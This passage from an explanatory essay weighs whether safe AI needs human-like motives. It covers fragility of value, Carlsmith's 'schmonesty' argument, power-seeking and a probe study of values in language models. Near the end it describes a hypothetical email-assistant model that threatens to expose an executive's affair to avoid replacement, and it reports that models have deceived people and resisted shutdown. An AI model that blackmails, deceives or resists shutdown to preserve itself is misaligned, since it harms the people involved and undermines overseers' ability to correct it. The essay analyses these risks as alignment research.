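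Byrnes worries more about an AI with fixed desires encountering something new. Suppose designers make it want "human flourishing" and then stop updating its desires. New technology may later create a situation that fits some of the phrase's associations but not others. A person judging whether this is flourishing consults her own social feelings, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AI without those feelings might extend it in a way that horrifies her. Byrnes offers no solution and describes the choice between the two risks as "pick your poison".

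A commenter replied that much of morality comes from culture. The commenter argued that for most of history people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer without objecting, and that concern for all of humanity owes a great deal to reasoning and writing. The commenter would rather have Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, rule the world than a randomly chosen person. Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that successful movements appeal to motives such as compassion, justice or spite, not to things nobody cares about, such as the number of leaves on trees.

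Another reader guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and credited good behaviour more to the police and people's need for one another than to social instincts. Byrnes agreed that his example shows only that kindness is possible, not how common it is. This weakens the case for copying human instincts wholesale, since a faithful copy could also reproduce the disposition to press the button. The same instincts contribute to hatred of outsiders, so a designer would have to select among them, and Byrnes doubts that designers will know how to build even the good ones.

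### Motives without their usual limits

Turchin uses the example of a fox in a henhouse to argue that even a harmless human motive may become dangerous outside the mind that restrained it. In another of his examples, a person wants to consume things and also to keep a small ecological footprint. Together these wishes can produce a moderate life, but an AI that maximised only the first might fill the universe with pleasure, and one that maximised only the second might try to stop existing.

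Ana's liking for cake has the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating *n* slices in an evening does her 4*n* − *n*² units of good. One slice is worth 3 and two are worth 4, but a third brings the total back to 3 and a fourth brings it to 0. An AI that counts slices correctly ranks two above one and one above none, but it also prefers 1,000 slices, which would be worth −996,000 to Ana. The AI's score and Ana's good differ only slightly over the amounts she normally eats, so the problem would be hard to notice on an ordinary evening.

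Yudkowsky made a broader claim, often called the fragility of value. If a powerful AI optimises the future for values slightly different from ours, the result may contain almost nothing that we value. Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* starts from the more hopeful idea that an AI whose values are close enough to ours will want to help us and should move towards full agreement. Whether this happens depends largely on which part of the AI's values is wrong. An AI that wants to help Ana but is wrong about cake has a reason to ask her and correct itself, while one that simply wants her to eat cake does not.

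Carlsmith has examined when the fragility claim holds. It depends on how hard the AI optimises, because similar values tend to recommend similar actions in ordinary situations and to diverge when a powerful optimiser searches for extreme ones. It also depends on what the AI values. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content in a world that a paperclip maximiser has filled with paperclips, and someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may not mind whether the universe contains paperclips or rocks. An AI that gets 99% of what it wants from a small share of the world's resources has less reason to seize the rest, and one that gives even a little weight to other people's values may leave them something.

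The theoretical argument also seems to apply to people. Two friends differ slightly in their values, so by this argument each one's ideal future should be almost worthless to the other. Carlsmith finds this doubtful and suspects that he would like many other people's ideal futures. But an AI's values may differ from ours much more than one person's differ from another's, so the human case is only limited reassurance about AI. He thinks the subject needs more rigorous work.

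### Safe motives that are not human

In a later essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts the fragility claim for an AI that optimises the long-term future very hard for slightly wrong values, but he says no one should build such an AI. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives that lead to disaster. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but that an AI could still follow instructions safely if it reliably rejected opportunities to seize power.

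He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from lying its way to power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts agree in the situations the AI meets. People's concepts of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and two people whose concepts differ can both be trustworthy. But the mismatch makes the second AI's behaviour harder to predict.

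The AI would rule out dishonest actions and then choose among the rest on other grounds. Carlsmith compares this with recognising pictures of cats. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still label most cat pictures correctly, but the oddity may matter much more if someone uses the program to find the most cat-like image possible. He also notes that even the most "schmonest" action, the one that best fits a slightly odd concept of honesty, need not involve taking over the world. Maximising long-term outcomes is more dangerous because power helps with almost any such goal, including a good one, so on the standard argument even an AI with perfect values would take over.

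An AI that filters out plans that involve lying may still find a route to power without lies. If its aversion to lying is too weak, a large enough prize will outweigh it, and if the aversion is too strong, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities people can also restrict from outside. He thinks relying on a superintelligence with alien drives would be extremely dangerous and people should try hard to avoid it.

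Carlsmith's disagreement with Byrnes is narrower than it may seem, because by "human-like" motives he means motives built from human concepts. A machine that maximised paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would be human-like in this sense, though it would have none of our drives. They disagree about whether a learned concept will remain reliable in new situations without human feelings to support it. Byrnes expects powerful AIs to face situations very unlike their training, while Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to keep the difference small.

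Ana's assistant could probably be safe in Carlsmith's sense without sharing her hunger or caring about her. It could order dinner when she asks and refuse to open her friend's medical records. But if she forgot to mention the blood test, it might order dinner without asking whether she could eat.

### What language models take from human text

Language models learn from human writing, so they may acquire human-like motives even if no one deliberately trains them to. Carlsmith argues that this training gives models concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on, which makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. But a model can represent a human motive without having that motive itself.

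The distinction matters for interpreting *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which looked for ten human values inside six small open models. Two of the ten, satiety and rest, are close to what Ana wants this evening. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 relevant sentences and 400 irrelevant ones, explained each in a short passage, and rated every word or part of a word in the passages for relevance from 0 to 6. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple detector that predicts these ratings from a model's internal activity.

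The probes were trained only on abstract descriptions, but they also responded to the matching values in stories about particular events and in written reasoning about decisions. Zhang and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity in the direction each probe had identified. This shifted the models' judgements about events and their choices between actions, but not their interpretation of the abstract descriptions.

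The experiment is good evidence that the models' representations of values can influence their choices. It doesn't show that the models want food or rest, because the researchers induced the effect and the choices were in written scenarios. GPT-4o also produced the training material and the ratings, so the probes partly reflect its version of each value, although three other models' ratings of the stories largely matched GPT-4o's.

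A model's behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a model plays a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced, and threatens to reveal an affair by the executive responsible. The threat alone doesn't show whether the model has something like a survival drive, is continuing the story as a human character would, or wants to stay switched on only so that it can finish its work.

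According to Carlsmith, models have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly for goals people can recognise, such as being helpful or completing a task. He allows that some of these results might instead reflect models that have come to value power or survival for its own sake. When he wrote, he had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange, inhuman goal, though he thought this could change quickly.

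The commenter who would rather be ruled by Claude Opus thought a model might acquire decent social instincts from human writing and later training. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, mostly because they imitate people. But he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence on later systems, which would make that imitation matter less. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules.
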